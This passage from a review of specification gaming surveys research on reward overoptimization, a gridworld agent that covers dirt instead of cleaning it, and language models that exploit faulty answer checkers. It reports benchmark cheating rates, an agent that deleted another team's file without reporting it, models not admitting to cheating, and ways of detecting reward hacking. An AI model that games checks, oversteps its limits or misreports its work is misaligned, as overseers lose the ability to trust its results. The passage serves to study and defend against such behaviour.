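Each of these needs information that the proxy doesn't contain: a trustworthy policy, a list of forbidden states or a bound on the proxy's error.

### Plotting two scores

The van's table is an example of the basic test for specification gaming. The designer scores the agent on a measure it was not trained on, then plots that score and the training score against the amount of optimisation. If the training score keeps rising while the other falls, further training is doing harm.

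*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the usual form of this test for language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and trained smaller reward models on these labels as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the larger model's score, called the gold score.

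They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n moves the policy log n − (n − 1)/n nats from its starting point, which is about 6 nats for 1,000 replies. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

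Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The first returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the second at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the gold score for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. This result supports the penalty less than Korbak and colleagues' argument would suggest, although Gao and colleagues warn that it may depend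 on their settings.

Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the second score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted those judgements with half the error of a quadratic curve.

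How far a designer can safely optimise also depends on how much data her proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in intended reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of the intended reward, and p the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit and may lower the intended reward. Data helps slowly: if p is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40 per cent. The proof assumes that rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, so it excludes heavy-tailed errors. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the predicted form explained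 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

In all these experiments, the second score also came from a model. If the gold model and the proxy share a mistake, such as overrating long replies, both scores rise and the plot doesn't reveal the problem. The second score also stops being a useful check if the designer keeps adjusting the agent until that score looks good, because she has then made it part of the proxy.

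### A robot that hides dirt

In a real task, a designer can rarely measure the intended reward exactly. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small world where she could measure it. The world has 25 cells, four with dirt and one with a bin. The agent can move, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. It carries one piece of dirt at a time and deposits it by vacuuming at the bin.

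The proxy reward is the number of cells that a sensor detects as empty or covered. It starts at 20 and can reach at most 24, because the bin's cell never counts. Covering a piece of dirt or picking it up adds 1 to the proxy, but the intended reward is 1 for each piece delivered to the bin. Osei first checked the gap between the two rewards with two hand-written programs on 20 random layouts. The program that covered dirt averaged 24.0 on the proxy and delivered nothing, while the one that took dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 and delivered an average of 3.6 pieces.

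She then trained a neural network with Q-learning on a single layout, with 40 steps per episode. Its reward was the increase in the proxy plus a small bonus for moving towards dirt or the bin. The bonus does not change which policy is best. After 500 episodes, the agent covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none.

A second agent trained for 800 episodes with an added penalty of 2 for each piece of dirt it covered, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end of an episode. Covering dirt takes one action, but delivering it takes a long sequence that random exploration seldom finds, so Osei also gave this agent 20 demonstration episodes of cleaning without covering. These supplied half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience had overwritten the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back towards the first agent's level.

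| Final run | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with penalties and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score, out of 24 | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |

Nobody could tell the two agents apart by their proxy scores.

Osei also proves an exact relation for this world:

increase in proxy = pieces delivered + cost

where the cost is the number of pieces covered, plus 1 if the agent ends the episode carrying dirt. If a program stopped the agent from exceeding a cost of K, the number of deliveries would therefore be at least the increase in the proxy minus K, in every episode and not only on average. She did not train an agent with such a limit.

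The relation also shows how much the designer had to know. The intended reward equals the increase in the proxy minus the cost, so a penalty of 1 instead of 2 would have trained the agent on exactly what Osei wanted, apart from the bonus for movement. She could write that penalty because she already knew both ways of cheating. Few designers know this in advance, and most tasks have no such exact relation.

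The experiment also can't show how much the penalties contributed, because Osei reports only one final run of each agent, and the second agent had longer training and demonstrations as well as the penalties. Some of the reported results also conflict. Osei describes the second agent as never abandoning dirt, but its reported cost of 1 means it finished with a piece undelivered. The first agent's proxy score of 23 implies an increase of 3, but the paper gives 2.

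### Errors in checkable answers

Training on mathematics and programming problems looks safer, because a program can check each answer. But a checker can accept wrong answers, for instance when a piece of code passes the available tests and fails on other inputs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how badly this can end. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

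In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30 per cent correct answers, 30 per cent wrong answers that the checker would accept and 40 per cent answers that it would reject, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. By the end, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

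The reward depends only on the total probability of accepted answers, not on how many of these are correct. Two effects can increase the share of errors:

- Training reinforces errors in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a growing share tends to speed up its own growth.
- An update that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may make errors more likely still, because the same parameters produce both. This effect can also work in the opposite direction.

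In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. When that share was 10 per cent, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect the wrong answers a checker accepts from the training record alone. The record contains the prompts, the answers, the checker's verdicts and everything calculated from them. None of these depend on whether an accepted answer is correct, so training with a perfect checker and training with a faulty one can produce identical records. For the same reason, no method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer errors without risking the loss of correct answers. The proof allows any pattern of right and wrong answers that fits the checker's verdicts, but a person who understands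 the task can rule out most of those patterns by reading some answers.

The proposed remedy is to audit a sample of accepted answers and add a term to each update that makes the errors found by the audits less probable. The program keeps only the part of this term that leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged, so that probability moves from errors to correct answers. On the test, 97.2 per cent of answers were correct when every accepted answer was audited in training, and 95.2 per cent when a random quarter were. However, the audits were always right, and the task had one simple way to cheat, which the model had learned before reinforcement learning began. A sample may miss rarer or more varied errors.

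Gaming can also have effects outside the task where a model learned it. Anthropic studied this in 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) cite that study in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* when they warn that a model whose hacking goes uncaught could become misaligned more broadly. If so, accepting a wrong answer during training can do harm beyond that task.

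### How often current models cheat

Dharna and colleagues conclude from 26 cases in different areas of machine learning that large models trained on internet data have not removed specification gaming and can make it worse. Recent tests show that its frequency varies widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent.

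Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which helps keep the results an independent measure.

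A low rate in one set of tests doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on finding hidden strings in simulated computer systems, under explicit rules. All five tried to break the rules, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These were earlier models doing a different task, so the figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's.

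Asking the agent whether it cheated is an unreliable test. AISI reports that models in its experiments did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Reading the agent's records works better, but it depends heavily on what the agent writes down. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small detector on records of agents working at a computer terminal. It caught 83 per cent of runs with cheating while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of honest ones. A version given only the commands and their outputs, without the agent's written reasoning, caught 23 per cent. Commands that search for or open the checker's files were among the most useful signs of cheating.

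A designer can also set tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Meek and colleagues used programming problems from ImpossibleBench, whose tests are deliberately corrupted so that correct code fails them. Any pass is evidence of gaming, so nobody has to judge the agent's intentions. Of 103 recorded attempts by the open model Qwen3.5-27B, 42 ended in a successful hack.

### A checklist for designers

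Each kind of specification has its own weaknesses, so the warning signs differ. A warning sign means only that something may be wrong, so someone has to look at what the agent is doing.

| What the designer writes down | Where errors enter | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A reward or score | Points that the agent can collect repeatedly, or a cost that nobody included | A return higher than completing the task could earn; an independent score that falls as the return rises |
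| A success likelihood | The scale of the rewards, and inference that assumes good luck | Predicted success well above the observed rate; worse results at a lower temperature |
| A preference distribution | Numbers that the designer meant as strength of dislike and the algorithm treats as frequencies; the way she divides up states | Regular visits to a disliked state; different behaviour after splitting one state into three |
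| Examples of success | States that the classifier has never seen, and failures that look like successes | High-scoring states that a person rejects after seeing them from another angle |
| A draft reward, treated as evidence | A prior that excludes the intended reward, or a wrong model of the designer's mistakes | Corrections that every candidate reward made improbable; confidence in situations unlike the training environment |
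| A reference policy | Rare behaviour that the proxy overrates and a trusted person would never show | Behaviour that has become hundreds of times more common than before; much less variety among correct answers |
| Forbidden states and limits | Missing entries, failures of recognition, and risks too rare to appear in the data | Violations above the limit in fresh runs; near misses in places that are not on the list |
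| A program that checks answers | Wrong answers that pass | Errors in a random audit of accepted answers; passes on tasks that are impossible to do honestly |
| A model of the world, where the agent plans with one | Outcomes that the model omits or makes too unlikely | Returns in reality that fall short of the planned ones, especially for the plans that looked best |
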